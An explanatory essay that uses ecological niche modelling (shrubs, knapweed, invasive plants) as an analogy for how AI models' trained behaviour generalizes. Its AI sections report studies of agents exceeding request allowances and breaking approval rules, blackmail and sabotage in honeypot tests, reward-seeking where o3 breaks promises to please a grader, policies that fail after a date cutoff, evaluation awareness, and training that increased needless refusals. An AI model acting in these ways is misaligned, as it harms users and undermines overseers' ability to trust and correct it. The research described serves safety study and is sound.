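The formula compares ideal plans, which training may not find. The penalty is also the same for one violation as for twenty, so an agent that has already broken a rule has no further reason to avoid violations during that task.

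### Why including allowed cases wasn't enough

Without the penalty, the model learned to exceed its allowance. On request-limited tasks, profitable violations rose from 12.5% of attempts before training to 70.8% after. The model also did more real work, including on the twins with larger allowances. A developer who looked only at the quality of the work would have thought the model had improved.

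Shen then varied the share of conflict tasks, in which the model gains by breaking the rules, and filled the rest of the training with matching tasks that had larger allowances. After equal amounts of training, the rate of profitable violations on new tasks was 18.8% with a 25% share of conflict tasks and 81.3% when every task was a conflict task. But the matching tasks only delayed the problem. After 128 training updates, the model trained on the 25% mixture committed profitable violations in 97.9% of attempts.

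This model had trained on both allowed and forbidden cases, and its instructions always stated the limit, but it got the same reward whether or not it stayed within that limit. An ecologist would get a similar result by surveying where a species is absent and then fitting a model without those data. Paired cases can teach a limit only if the training signal differs between the two cases.

### From request limits to outdated approvals

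Shen tested whether the penalty's effect carried over to a different kind of rule. The models had trained only on allocating resources and staying within request limits. In the new tasks, they had to finish some work and publish it with a current test report and a valid approval. Partway through, the project's owner changed the testing rules, so the old report was out of date even though the work hadn't changed. A later review also changed the terms of the approval.

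On 32 unseen tasks of this kind, the model trained with the penalty completed the work without breaking a rule in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the model trained without it. Both models always finished the work. The starting model, before either kind of training, had a rate of 67.2%, so about 22 points of the 36-point gap are an improvement on it. The other 14 points arise because training on task reward alone made the model break rules more often, and that habit also transferred to the unseen tasks.

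The benefit was smaller in some other tests. When Shen combined changing approvals with a permission that the owner withdrew and later restored, the safe completion rate was 45.3% without the penalty and 56.3% with it. In another test, the models trained on software repair and then had to allocate resources. Profitable violations were less common with the penalty (27.4% compared with 45.2%). But the penalty-trained model broke the rules as often overall as the untrained one, in 39 of 62 attempts each.

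The penalty also worked less well when Shen applied it to a model that had already learned to exceed its allowance. That model still broke the rules in 34 of 48 attempts on request-limited tasks, compared with 4 of 48 for a model trained with the penalty from the start. The two tests used different sets of tasks, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that developers should teach a limit before the model learns to exceed it.

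Each comparison used one trained model per method, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance in training. Shen expects larger models to start out safer but thinks they might also find subtler violations, and hasn't tested either idea. The rules were also unusually clear, because the instructions stated them and software could check every action against them. In many workplaces, the relevant rule is unwritten or people disagree about what it means, so a developer has no reliable way to decide when to apply the penalty.

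Stating a rule clearly isn't always enough for existing agents either. *BARC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on ordinary requests that could have risky consequences. In many failures, the agent found the document that set the limit and still did everything the user had asked. Other agents treated approval for one action as permission for a different one. The agents judged limits on handling files more consistently than limits on communication.

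### Unsafe compliance and needless refusal

As before, harmful requests correspond to occupied sites. Unsafe compliance is then like missing an occupied site, and needless refusal is like predicting a species where it is absent. Training that pushes a model toward restraint everywhere reduces unsafe compliance but increases needless refusal.

Shen's twins provide a rough measure of both errors. The agent should stay within the smaller allowance but be willing to make additional requests under the larger one. The table shows how often each model made additional requests in 48 attempts per allowance, and combines the two rates into a TSS.

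| Model | Broke no rule with the smaller allowance | Made lawful use of the larger allowance | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.9% | 68.8% | 0.42 |
| Trained on task reward only | 25.0% | 100% | 0.25 |
| Trained with the penalty | 91.7% | 93.8% | 0.85 |

The model trained with the penalty was therefore safer than the untrained model and also made more use of its permission. In one pair of tasks, it made 9 requests under the smaller allowance and 17 under the larger one, and its completed work rose from 0.708 to 1.000. It also did fairly well under a new kind of limit, a separate allowance for each account. It broke this limit in 15 of 96 attempts, compared with 33 for the untrained model and 78 for the model trained only on task reward.

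An agent that makes few requests can often still reach the basic goal, so making few requests isn't quite the same as needless refusal. Every task also had an acceptable way to finish, so the agent never needed to turn one down. Shen's results therefore don't show whether the penalty would make a model refuse whole tasks it should accept.

Two experiments described earlier give some reason to worry about this. OpenAI's training in beneficial traits made refusals more common even in everyday conversations, and two models in the pilot by Nawal and colleagues stopped using their web tool for harmless requests. The pilot's training data included ordinary answers but no tool calls, so it had no examples where using a tool was the right response. Adding harmless requests that the model answers by fetching a web page might have kept the models using the tool, but Nawal and colleagues didn't test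 this.

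## Learning causes instead of correlates

Training data can cover a wide range of conditions and show where a behavior should stop, yet still teach a model to rely on the wrong variable. The model will predict well until it is used somewhere that variable no longer changes together with the right one.

### Elevation and temperature

Ecologists call a variable a direct (or proximal) predictor if it affects the species itself, for example by limiting its growth. An indirect predictor is only correlated with direct predictors. For most plants, temperature is a direct predictor and elevation is an indirect one, because plants on a mountain respond to the cold rather than to the height itself.

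Suppose a shrub can live where the mean temperature is between 5 and 10 °C, and the air cools by 6.5 °C for every kilometer of elevation. On a mountain range where the mean temperature at sea level is 20 °C, the shrub lives between about 1,540 and 2,310 meters. A model that uses only elevation will predict where the shrub lives on this range just as well as a model that uses temperature.

The modeler then applies both models to a range farther from the equator, where the mean temperature at sea level is 12 °C. The shrub could live there between about 310 and 1,080 meters, and the temperature model predicts this correctly. The elevation model still predicts 1,540 to 2,310 meters, where the mean temperature is between 2 and −3 °C, so it misses every suitable place and marks only places that are too cold. MESS would give no warning if elevation were the only variable, because the training data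 included all these elevations.

Giving the model both variables doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the true suitability score simply equals the temperature T, and the model's score is

a × T + b × E + c

where E is elevation in kilometers. On the home range, T = 20 − 6.5 × E, so the model can replace temperature with elevation without changing any prediction. Every pair of weights with a − b/6.5 = 1 fits the home data perfectly, given the right constant c. If sea level on the new range is warmer by Δ degrees (or colder, if Δ is negative), each prediction is off by

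b × Δ / 6.5

Here Δ is −8. If all the weight is on elevation (b = −6.5), the model treats every site as 8 °C warmer than it is. If the weight is split evenly (b = −3.25), the error is 4 °C, and if it is all on temperature, there is no error. Records from a range at another latitude would help distinguish between these weights, but more records from the home range wouldn't.

On real mountains the correlation isn't perfect, since shaded slopes are colder than sunny ones at the same height, so the home data do contain some information about which variable matters. But the fitting procedure doesn't test for causes, so the modeler has to supply any knowledge of them. *Predictive habitat distribution models in ecology* (Guisan and Zimmermann, 2000) describes niche models as static and probabilistic because they statistically relate where species live to their present environment.

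### Choosing predictors for fifty invasive plants

In 2017, Petitpierre, Broennimann and colleagues tested whether such knowledge helps (*Selecting predictors to maximize the transferability of species distribution models*). They studied 50 plants native to Eurasia or North America that had invaded the other continent. They trained models in each plant's native range, using ten strategies for choosing among 27 climate variables, and tested them in the invaded range. They also tested the models in Australia, which 38 of the plants had invaded.

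They scored the models by sensitivity and the Boyce index, which depend mainly on presence records, because absences are unreliable in a region that a plant is still invading. The Boyce index runs from −1 to 1 and is high when records become more frequent, relative to chance, as predicted suitability rises. They called a model transferable if its sensitivity was at least 0.8 and its Boyce index at least 0.7.

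In the native range, models with all 27 variables had the highest sensitivity. In the invaded range on the other northern continent, two other strategies did best on average:

- A standard set of variables that ecologists already knew to affect plants had a sensitivity of 0.76 and a Boyce index of 0.81.
- The first two principal components of all 27 variables had a sensitivity of 0.83 and a Boyce index of 0.81.

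In Australia, the choice of strategy made no significant difference.

The standard set's success is evidence for direct predictors, but the principal components did at least as well, even though no plant responds directly to a mixture of many variables. The components may have succeeded because there were only two of them, and because Petitpierre and colleagues computed them from all the ranges together, so they contained some information about the invaded climates. The researchers recommend the components only where the correlations among the variables will stay the same. They prefer the standard set for forecasts under climate change, which may alter those correlations.

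Scores in the native range correlated weakly or negatively with scores in the invaded range. This is a much worse result for cross-validation than Roberts and Hamann found for trees, and it suggests a modeler can't rely on native-range data to choose predictors.

Petitpierre and colleagues also searched about 2,000 sets of variables for the best model of each plant, and found a transferable one for 45 of the 50. None of the 50 best models used the standard set. The best set was a random choice of eight variables for 39 plants, a random choice that avoided strong correlations for six, and the two components for five. This is weak evidence against direct predictors, because the two random strategies each had 1,000 tries per plant and the standard set had one. The search also used records from the invaded range, which a forecaster wouldn't have, so it shows that a good set exists for most plants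 but not how to find it in advance.

Sets of variables that avoided strong correlations did no better on average than random sets. Correlated variables do harm only if their relationship differs in the new place, and the calculation for the shrub suggests that the correlations may have been similar enough on the two northern continents to do no harm.

Choosing direct predictors is also difficult. Petitpierre and colleagues point out that the variable closest to a species' physiology is often strongly correlated with several others and may never have been mapped. The variables in the best models differed between species, so even a good standard list won't suit every plant.

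### Do simpler models transfer better?

If a modeler doesn't know the causes, using fewer variables at least gives the model fewer coincidences to learn. A common rule is to use at most one variable for every ten presence records, and preferably one for every 15 or 20. By this rule, a model with all 27 climate variables needs at least 270 records.

*Assessing transferability of ecological models* (Wenger and Olden, 2012) compared machine-learning models with traditional linear models of trout in the western United States. The machine-learning models could fit their training data very well but transferred poorly unless the ecologists limited their complexity. The linear models transferred better. *Simpler Species Distribution Models Yield Better Predictions* (Wenger and Olden, 2013) described five models of brook trout. The simplest had the worst score on its training data but the best score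 in new places. Wenger and Olden explain that relationships between a species and its environment often vary from place to place, so a complex model learns details that are true only locally.

Liu and colleagues also found that invasive species models with fewer predictors transferred better. But Yates and colleagues describe the evidence on simplicity as mixed. Simple models have also given misleading predictions in new places, and complex models such as random forests and boosted regression trees have sometimes done well in areas without data. A complex model can also represent a response that varies between regions or seasons, though every added predictor creates more combinations of values that might not match the new place. Yates and colleagues doubt that any single algorithm is best in all circumstances.

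The shrub model uses only elevation and fails completely, while a more complex model with temperature, soil moisture and snow cover would probably transfer better. So the number of variables matters less than whether the relationships in the model hold elsewhere. Simplifying a model does harm when it removes a direct predictor, such as temperature, and keeps a stand-in, such as elevation. It helps when it removes relationships that are only locally true, which is also how Wenger and Olden explain their trout results.

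### Models built from physiology

A modeler can go further and build the causes into the model. A mechanistic niche model starts from measurements of how an organism works. Its parameters have biological meanings, so researchers can check them without distribution records.

For an invented example, consider a moth whose larvae develop faster in warm air. Researchers find that development takes 40 days at 20 °C and 80 days at 15 °C. If the speed of development is proportional to how far the temperature is above some threshold T₀, then

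(20 − T₀) × 40 = (15 − T₀) × 80

which gives a threshold of 10 °C and a requirement of 400 degree-days, meaning degrees above the threshold multiplied by days. A valley with a 100-day summer at 15 °C provides 500 degree-days, so the moth can complete a generation. A valley with a 120-day summer at 13 °C provides only 360, so it can't. The researchers can predict this for a continent where nobody has ever seen the moth.

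Experiments can also measure limits that no number of presence records would reveal. Researchers can put larvae in a chamber at 35 °C even if the moth's home region never gets that hot. Mechanistic models are therefore well suited to estimating the fundamental niche. For the same reason, they may predict too large a range at home, where competitors exclude the species from places it could otherwise tolerate.

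In 2018, Yates and colleagues expected some mechanistic models to transfer better but considered these models mostly undertested. A few studies had found them no better than ordinary correlative models. The necessary measurements exist for only a few well-studied species, and the relationships can still change from place to place. In the example, a moth population adapted to cold might have a threshold of 8 °C.

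Mechanistic and correlative models also differ less in practice than in theory, since many mechanistic models take some of their parameters from field records. Modelers can combine the two, for instance by calculating degree-days for every map cell and using the result as a predictor in a correlative model. The combined model would use what is known about the moth's development and learn the rest from records.

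### The coin at the end of the level

Machine-learning systems can learn an indirect predictor of reward. In the best-known case, Langosco and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train an agent on game levels where a coin always lay at the far right end. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. It could still jump over obstacles, but it pursued the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

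Like elevation for the shrub, the end of the level was a perfect predictor of reward during training and useless afterward. Researchers would like to predict which goal an agent will pursue when several fit its training.

In an ecology thesis, Pichler found that whether machine-learning algorithms can distinguish causal patterns from merely correlated ones depends on the algorithm, its settings and the data. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the corresponding question for agents. They trained small neural networks to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze, using an image of the maze. The objects came in three colors and four shapes. Some agents trained on one object and others trained on one and then another, which gave 108 agents with different training histories.

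Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first in 100 attempts. They tested 276 pairs, some of which included a color or shape that no agent had trained on. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though nothing in the training determined how an agent should choose. Brown and Young used some of an agent's choices to score each object, and the scores correctly predicted the agent's preference in 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties.

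An agent trained on a red cross could have learned to look for red things, crosses, or both. It strongly preferred crosses. An agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. In general, shape influenced later choices more than color did, and the cross had the most influence. Black had the least, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Earlier research found that this kind of network tends to classify by shape, so the ranking may not apply to other kinds of network.

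Agents also kept valuing features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the second goal's new feature. For example, an agent that already values red can find a red ring without learning anything about rings.

### Predicting which features an agent will pursue

Brown and Young built a simple mathematical model of this process. In their model, an object's value V is the sum of the values of its color and its shape, and an agent prefers object A to object B with probability

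1 / (1 + e^(V(B) − V(A)))

Training on a goal raises the goal's value toward a ceiling of 1/τ, where τ is a fitted number that reflects how imperfectly the agents pursue their goals. It also changes the value of every other feature x by

(1/τ − V(goal)) × M(x, goal) / M(goal, goal)

if training continues until the goal reaches the ceiling. V(goal) is the goal's value before this training. M measures how strongly learning about one thing carries over to another. Brown and Young estimated 57 numbers in all, including those behind M, and used the same 57 for every agent.

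The table applies this formula with their fitted numbers to three training histories, with all values starting at zero.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.11 |
| Red ring | 0.62 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

After training on the red cross, two thirds of the goal's value comes from its shape. Training on the red ring afterward gives rings a value of 0.50, compared with 0.82 without the earlier training, because red already provides part of the goal's value. The formula predicts that this agent will choose a cross over a ring of the same color about 57% of the time, even though the latest training rewarded only rings.

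The full model, which Brown and Young fitted to 298 agents, predicted the preferred object in 88% of pairs, again leaving out near ties. A version that used only the last stage of training was right in 77%. These figures come from the data used for fitting, but on a different measure of error the model did almost as well on training histories left out of the fitting (0.153, compared with 0.151 on all the data and 0.368 for random guessing). It also did fairly well on two-stage training when fitted only to agents with one stage. Ignoring the order of the stages made the predictions only slightly worse, so either order had a real but small effect or the model doesn't describe that effect well.

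This is good evidence that what an agent learns can be predictable even when the training data fit more than one goal. It depends on which features are easy for the agent to learn and on what the agent valued before. The same could be true of a language model, whose safety training comes after pretraining, but Brown and Young's agents were small networks in simple mazes with at most two stages of training. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once. Predicting what a language model will learn would require a list of features and probably many training runs.

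The mazes also differ from the shrub because their goal was a red cross. Redness and shape were both part of the goal, so neither was a stand-in for the real cause of reward. The experiment shows which correlate an agent picks up, but not how to make it pick the right one.

### Demonstrations with and without reasons

Anthropic's work on the honeypot tests includes a possible method. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of demonstrations and measured its average misalignment rate on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests.

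As described earlier, training on transcripts of an assistant resisting temptation in scenarios much like the tests lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%, while training on similar transcripts with more careful ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%. In both cases, a language model had removed every transcript in which the assistant gave in. Selecting transcripts by a preference model's score instead worked even less well.

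The better reasoning came from temporary instructions to be transparent, follow established norms or admit uncertainty about what is right. In the most effective version, which combined several of these, the assistant was to object openly to unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans. With nearly three times as much of this data, the rate fell to about 1%.

The assistant declines to do wrong in transcripts produced both with and without added instructions. In one transcript produced without them, an assistant that diagnoses damaged boats considers sabotaging a rival system and dismisses the idea in a couple of sentences. In another, produced with added instructions, an assistant explains that changing performance data would be falsification, agrees that the comparison with its rival is unfair, and plans to say so through proper channels. All this reasoning appears in the visible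 reply because Kutasov and colleagues had turned off the models' separate private reasoning.

The remaining dataset is very different from the tests, because a user faces a dilemma and asks for advice, and the assistant has no tools and nothing at stake. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defenses affect more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to name a new limit. It asks why an earlier automated response cut power to 47,000 customers, and suggests letting the defenses act automatically only where the effects are small and easy to reverse.

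Training on three million tokens of this advice matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of near-test transcripts. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of misbehavior than models trained on the near-test data.

Kutasov and colleagues tested which steps in producing the advice mattered by leaving some out. Normally, Claude drafts a user's question, reviews and rewrites it, answers it under added instructions to follow Claude's constitution, and rewrites the answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view.

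| Training data | Size | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (Claude Sonnet 4) | – | 22% |
| Near-test, selected for the right action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-test, with the best added instructions | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| Near-test, with added instructions, larger set | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice | 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice, without rewriting the questions | Not given | 2% |
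| Advice, without rewriting the answers | Not given | 19% |

The difference between 1% and 2% is within the margin of error, so rewriting the questions may not matter. Rewriting the answers accounts for nearly all the benefit.

### Are reasons like direct predictors?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behavior can work better than only demonstrating the behavior. In ecological terms, one could say that reasons act like direct predictors.

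In the near-test transcripts, the assistant makes the right choice in situations where it has a goal, something threatens it, and the emails suggest a dishonest way out. A model could learn to decline whenever it recognizes this plot, or it could learn that deceiving people and evading their oversight are wrong. Both rules fit every transcript, just as elevation and temperature both fit the shrub's home range. A reply that gives reasons draws attention to the deception, which should matter in other situations too.

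If this reading is right, reasons should help even in situations that look nothing like the training data. The advice result fits that prediction well. But the larger near-test set also contained reasons, and the model trained on it still did worse than the advice model on the broader assessment. So adding reasons to the transcripts wasn't enough to produce the widest transfer.

The shrub example suggests why. A niche model given both temperature and elevation can still put weight on elevation if the two always change together. Similarly, a language model trained on good reasons may still rely on the plot if every example shares it. The advice conversations don't have that plot, so they are like records from a flat region, where elevation hardly varies and the niche model has to use temperature. Changing the situation wasn't enough on its own either, since training on advice without rewritten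 answers left the rate at 19%. The best results seem to need both good answers and situations that lack the test's surface features.

Some reasons are also less direct than others. "This would break company policy" is a good guide in most workplaces, but a bad policy may permit something harmful. An assistant that had learned to decline only what policy forbids would then do the harmful thing, much as the elevation model fails at another latitude. "This would mislead the people responsible" is closer to what makes the action wrong. Kutasov and colleagues' added instructions included both kinds of reason, and comparing how far each kind transfers would be a useful test of the analogy.

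The analogy is weakest where a model states a reason without acting on it. A niche model that puts weight on temperature necessarily uses it in its predictions, but a language model can recite a principle and do something else, as Baines and colleagues saw with the charter of fairness rules. Kutasov and colleagues quote an encouraging transcript from the advice-trained model's blackmail test. The model considers five options, rejects blackmail as manipulative, and accepts that the company's leaders have the right to replace it. But one selected transcript can't show that the stated reasons produced the choice.

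### What else could explain the result

The amount of training data can't explain the advantage of reasons. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they cut each dataset to exactly 8,000 transcripts and repeated some of the measurements, and the advice set was also the smallest in tokens. Seeing the right action can't explain the advantage either, because the assistant resisted temptation in all the near-test transcripts. Similarity to the test also can't explain why advice worked so well.

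A more serious alternative explanation is that the responses were better in general. The added instructions and the rewriting could have made the answers clearer, more careful and more consistent with the constitution, as well as better reasoned. Selecting transcripts by preference-model score worked poorly, which is some evidence that not every kind of quality helps. But that evidence is weak, because Kutasov and colleagues think this preference model's scores were a poor measure of behavior in these scenarios. They also list data quality among their main lessons.

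The models may also have learned an attitude instead of reasons. The most effective instructions told the assistant to defer to humans and avoid deception, and a model that had only become more deferential would do well on all three tests. The models may instead have learned to write out their options before acting. With private reasoning turned off, they could think only in the visible reply, and a few paragraphs of reflection might prevent blackmail regardless of the reasons they contained.

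Whether a model recognizes tests is harder to assess. Anthropic pretrained Claude Sonnet 4 before publishing the blackmail scenario, so the model couldn't have read about that test. Training on thousands of similar scenarios could still teach a model what such tests look like. The advice conversations are less likely to do this because they don't resemble the tests. But a model that examines its situation more carefully might also notice more often that it is artificial, and we can't tell from a low misalignment rate whether it did.

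Developers could distinguish between some of these explanations by training one copy of a model on the rewritten advice and another on the same recommendations with the reasons deleted. If the copy trained without reasons also reached about 1%, the reasons would not account for the result. Developers could also write tests where the plot and the reasons imply different actions, such as one where an assistant facing replacement has explicit permission to copy its files to a backup. A model that had learned the plot would refuse, while one that had learned the reasons would make the copy.

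## When the relationship itself changes

A niche model can use the right variables and still fail in a new region, because the species may respond to those variables differently there. Anyone who transfers a model assumes stationarity, meaning that the relationship learned in training holds elsewhere. Ecologists who study invasive species usually call this assumption niche conservatism.

### Why the conditions give no warning

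Suppose a plant's home region has many places with 300 mm of rain a year. The plant can tolerate that little rain, but a native grass crowds it out. Another continent has the same range of climates but no such grass, and the plant thrives there at 300 mm. A niche model fitted to the home region wrongly predicts that the 300 mm places on the other continent are unsuitable. A novelty index such as MESS does not flag them as novel, because it compares only the climates.

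To detect the change, the modeler needs records of the plant from the new continent or a map of the grass.

The index can flag these sites if the modeler compares them only with places where the plant lives in its native range. But the niche model already predicts that the plant won't live in such climates, and the index would give the same score whether or not the plant could survive there.

### The spotted knapweed

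Something like this happened with spotted knapweed, a European plant whose invasion of North America was easier to predict from pooled records. *Evidence of climatic niche shift during biological invasion* (Broennimann, Treier and colleagues, 2007) compared 275 records from Europe with 1,685 from western North America, where the plant infests more than three million hectares. The climates of the two regions overlap extensively, but the vast majority of the American populations grew in climates unlike those of any European population, and these climates were mostly drier.

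The researchers fitted eight kinds of model, 100 times each. Models fitted in Europe had an AUC of around 0.9 there. When these models were tested in North America, the best kind had an AUC of about 0.6, and most of the others did no better than chance. Models fitted in North America failed in Europe too. Using simpler annual climate variables improved the transfers somewhat, so overly detailed models may explain part of the failure, but not most of it.

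The European models correctly predicted that knapweed could live around Victoria, British Columbia, where it first arrived in the west. *Contrasting spatio-temporal climatic niche dynamics during the eastern and western invasions* (Broennimann, Mráz and colleagues, 2014) uses dated records to show when the predictions went wrong. The eastern invasion began in Massachusetts in 1884 and gradually filled climates much like those the plant occupies in Europe. The western invasion stayed near Victoria for about 40 years, then expanded abruptly into drier climates and later into warmer ones. An ecologist who checked the European model against the first few decades of western records would have found little wrong with it.

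### Competitors, predators and adaptation

Several things could have changed knapweed's relationship with climate in the west:

- **Competitors.** In experiments, grassland plants from eastern North America held knapweed back more than western ones did. Overgrazing from the 1930s on may have weakened the western competition further.
- **Predators.** Knapweed has largely escaped the root-eating insects that attack it in Europe, even though people have introduced some of them to control it.
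- **Adaptation.** Populations from western North America grow faster than European ones of the same type. Introduced plants also show less activity in genes linked to defense, which would fit a plant that has evolved to spend less on defense and more on growth.

Broennimann and colleagues think that several of these causes worked together, but say that ecologists need more experiments to separate them.

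How a modeler can fix the model depends on the cause. Losing a competitor changes only the realized niche, so a map of competitors could be enough. Adaptation changes the fundamental niche, which a map of the new region wouldn't reveal, so the modeler would need records of the plants that now live there or experiments on them. Distribution records alone can't show which of the two happened, as *Adaptive plasticity and niche expansion in an invasive thistle* cautions about a close relative of knapweed.

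Knapweed's cold limit, however, is still about the same in the west as in Europe, perhaps because physical stress sets a species' limit at the harsh end of a gradient while competitors set it at the mild end. If that is generally true, a model's predictions should be more reliable near the harsh end.

### How often niches shift

Knapweed turned out to be unusual. *Climatic niche shifts are rare among terrestrial plant invaders* (Petitpierre, Kueffer and colleagues, 2012) examined 50 plants that had spread between Eurasia and North America. Only seven had more than 10% of their invaded distribution outside their native niche, and knapweed was the only one above 50%. Niche models fitted to native records predicted poorly for ten of the 50.

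This result depends on Petitpierre and colleagues' decision to consider only climates that exist in both ranges. If a plant moves into a climate that its home region doesn't have, it may have been able to live there all along, so the move isn't evidence that the plant has changed.

For example, suppose an invasive plant has 100 records in its new range. Eighty are in climates it uses at home, eight are in climates that exist at home but that it doesn't use there, and 12 are in climates that don't exist at home. If we leave out the last group, 8 of 88 records (9%) are outside the native niche, which is below the 10% threshold for a shift. If we include that group, the share rises to 20 of 100 (20%), and the plant counts as having shifted.

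Webber, Le Maitre and Kriticos (2012), in *Comment on "Climatic Niche Shifts Are Rare among Terrestrial Plant Invaders"*, pointed out the shifts that this method excludes. Guisan, Petitpierre and colleagues (2012), in their *Response to comment*, described the main complaint as being that the method omits climates the two ranges don't share. *Climatic niche shifts are common in introduced plants* (2017) reported shifts in 65% to 100% of 815 species, depending on how it measured them.

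*Climatic niche conservatism in non-native plants* (Riera, Vilà and colleagues, 2025) shows how both conclusions can come from the same data. The study examined 158 plants introduced to mainland Spain and divided the climates each plant occupies into four groups.

| Climates the plant occupies | Average share | Has its response to climate changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Both at home and in Spain (stability) | 75% | No |
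| Only at home, though Spain has them too (unfilling) | 15% | Probably not; it may not have spread there yet |
| Only in Spain, though its home has them too (expansion) | 6% | Yes, if it could have reached them at home |
| Only in Spain, and its home doesn't have them (pioneering) | 3% | Unknown |

If a shift means more than 10% in any of the last three groups, 61% of the plants shifted. But expansion, the only group that is good evidence of a changed relationship, was below 10% for more than 80% of the plants. Riera and colleagues also note that the 10% threshold is partly arbitrary.

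I think Petitpierre and colleagues made the right choice for testing stationarity, but their critics have a point about forecasting, since a forecast for a plant in a new climate will be wrong whatever the reason. Pioneering and expansion also call for different remedies, because pioneering reveals a gap in the training data, while expansion can occur without one.

Some apparent shifts may come from scarce data rather than from changes in the species. The plants in Spain shifted more if they occupied a narrow range of climates at home. *Smaller climatic niche shifts in invasive than non-invasive alien ant species* (Bates, Ollier and Bertelsmeier, 2020) found the same pattern in 82 ant species. A species that occupies few climates at home may tolerate many more, and its home records wouldn't show this.

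### Behavior that depends on being graded

So far, the language model has corresponded to the niche model. The AI version of a failure of stationarity is easier to understand if we compare the language model with the species instead. A developer observes how the language model behaves in training and testing, then expects it to behave the same way in use. This expectation can fail if the model's behavior depends on whether it believes someone is grading it, even if users send exactly the requests the developer tested.

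In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model, each on thousands of synthetic documents. One copy learned that graders reward one style of code and users prefer another, while the other copy learned the reverse. Both copies then did the same coding tasks.

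If 80% of the first copy's programs use a certain style when the grader supposedly likes it, and 30% of the second copy's programs use it when users supposedly like it, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. The gap would be negative for a model that followed users' supposed preferences more often than the grader's.

Giving the grader and the users conflicting preferences was important. In earlier trials that specified only one party's preference, the models often treated it as everyone's, so the researchers couldn't tell whose preference a model was following.

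They applied the method to several versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning that taught skills, before any safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, training made little difference.

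The same method worked for honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool. One set of documents described the grader as rewarding finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty, and the other described the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finished tasks | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
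|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The task was the same in both columns, so any novelty index would give it the same score. A developer who saw only the 9% could easily conclude that the later version was more honest.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an open model, one each to please users, graders and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had learned to please. They also measured a version of the model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style of code, the gap in the grader's favor was 86 points for this version and 33 for the original.

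The evidence is strong for these tests but narrow. The upward trend varied between tests, all the environments were coding or similar agentic work, and some documents may have been more persuasive than others for reasons unrelated to graders. The o3 versions also differ from the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training. Still, Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to make models more reward-seeking, which fits the prediction that varied training favors strategies that work everywhere.

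### Policies that come apart outside training

A model can behave differently outside training without reasoning about graders. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. The researchers trained a small language model to imitate two conditional policies, or ways of behaving that depend on the situation, called Alice and Bob. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, while Bob does the opposite. At first, the model behaved like each about half the time.

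They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, but only on questions labeled A. The model came to behave like Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labeled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labeled B, even though the questions differed only in their labels. Training on B had the opposite effect. The pattern also appeared in larger models, and when two different sets of questions replaced the labels.

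Reinforcement learning made Alice more common, and Alice refused B questions, though nothing in the training rewarded the model for refusing them. In a mathematical version of this process, the policies that earn the most reward in training eventually displace the rest. If several earn the same reward, those that were more common at the start grow faster. The model's behavior outside training therefore depends partly on what it was already inclined to do, as with the pretraining prior.

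Another version tested a plausible remedy, repeatedly retraining a model on the latest tasks. Each policy answered questions labeled with years up to a cutoff of 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions fixed the refusals for 2025, and further training on 2026 questions fixed those for 2026, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout. Barzdukas and colleagues had in mind a model that behaves well on tasks that predate the end of its training and pursues other goals afterward. Each update could delay that change in behavior without preventing it.

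These experiments show that such failures are possible, but not that they are likely, because the researchers deliberately taught the models the policies that later caused them. A novelty index could also flag an unfamiliar label or year if the developer had included it as a variable. The developer would find it harder to include a cue they hadn't noticed, such as a small difference between real company emails and invented ones.

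### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could act as such a cue. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026) measured how often o3 mentioned being tested in its reasoning. During the skills training described above, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it hadn't trained on such tests. On tests of engineering skill, the share stayed at zero. Broader reasoning about how someone might score or monitor the model's work became more common on both kinds of test.

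OpenAI saw this broader reasoning become more common in more recent training runs too. Højmark and colleagues note that Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even when the model wrote nothing about grading.

Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily make a model behave well. In several of OpenAI's tests, o3 reasoned more about oversight as training went on but misbehaved about as often as before. It sometimes guessed wrong about what the test rewarded. Models that do behave well because they suspect a test may stop when they think nobody is checking. For example, a model might conclude that a customer with strict privacy rules doesn't keep logs.

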